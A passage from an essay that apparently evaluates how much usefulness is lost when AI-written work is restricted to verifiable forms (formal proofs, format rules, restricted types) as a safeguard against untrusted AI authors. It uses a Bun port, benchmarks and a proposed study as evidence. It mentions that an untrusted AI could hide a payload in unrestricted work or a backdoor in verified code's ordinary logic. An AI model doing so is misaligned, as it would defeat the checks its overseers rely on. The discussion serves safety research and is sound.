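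Benchmarks also don't measure maintenance, because nobody has to change a benchmark solution a year later. Sumner asked for Rust that closely resembled the Zig so that his team would recognise it. One function he shows keeps a comment explaining why TypeScript lets an import share its name with something else in the file. A normaliser would remove that comment and the names of local variables. The team could keep notes in a separate file, but somebody would have to write and update them.

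Safety checks can slow a program down. Bun's Zig version had no bounds checks on macOS and Linux, while the Rust version has them and still handles 2.8 to 4.8 per cent more web requests per second on Linux. Sumner attributes some of this gain to optimization across C++ and Rust code, so the figures don't isolate how much the checks slow Bun down. They do show that a memory-safe version of a large program can be at least as fast as the original. A fully verified program can still be slow, as Astra's Sudoku solver was. Proving every message between agents, as in Tailor's protocol, adds a median delay of nearly half a minute.

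Bounds checks can also make a program crash where it previously kept running. During the port, an agent left in a temporary value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, which triggered an old counting error. The Rust version crashed instead of writing past the end of an array. A crash is safer than silent corruption, but users are likely to notice it sooner and may blame the restriction.

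Many tasks have no formal specification, and this may exclude more work than any of the other drawbacks. Bun is supposed to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and Bun's tests record the expected behaviour in a huge number of examples. Turning that behaviour into a formal specification would be a large project, and Dodds's experience with PDF suggests that the result might not be coherent. The user could ask for a weaker proof, such as one that rules out run-time errors. Philipp's agents produced such proofs for most of their security software, but software that has one can still contain a backdoor in its ordinary logic.

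### Will the loss shrink?

Supporters of restrictions expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models improve, and good evidence supports this on well-defined tasks. Format rules hardly affect recent closed models on ordinary benchmarks. AI agents can now write proofs that until recently would have taken experts months, and the Bun port has made switching languages look practical.

Critics think the most valuable work is open-ended. They can point to Opus 4.7's loss on hard mathematics, which suggests the loss may move to harder tasks instead of disappearing. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent also succeeded about a third less often with restricted data types. A stronger model may not fix that, because the restriction withholds information the agent needs.

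How much usefulness survives depends on the share of valuable work that fits the restricted form and on how well the AI does that work compared with an unrestricted version. Suppose a company can restrict 40 per cent of its AI work, measured by value, and the AI does that part 95 per cent as well. The restricted system then keeps 38 per cent of the original value, and would keep only 40 per cent even if the AI did the restricted work as well as the unrestricted version. The company could leave the other 60 per cent unrestricted, but an untrusted author could then hide a payload there.

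Nearly all the benchmarks measure how well the AI works under a restriction, but the disagreement is mainly about how much work can be done under one. Better models could increase that share by helping people turn vague requests into specifications, though the user would have to check any specification that an untrusted author wrote.

To estimate both numbers, researchers could take a random sample of finished jobs from companies that use AI heavily and weight each job by what the company would pay for it. They would record which jobs people could put into restricted form and how many hours that took them. The same model would then do those jobs with and without the restriction, on the same budget and with equally careful prompts, and a timeout would count as a failure. Some months later, other developers would modify the results, and the researchers would measure how much harder the missing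 names and comments made that work.

Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether people can restrict a growing share of the work. If the share stayed at 40 per cent while the AI's performance under the restriction approached an unrestricted system's, the critics would be right about where the value lies. Companies could also run a simpler test by letting teams turn the restriction off and counting how many still use it a year later.
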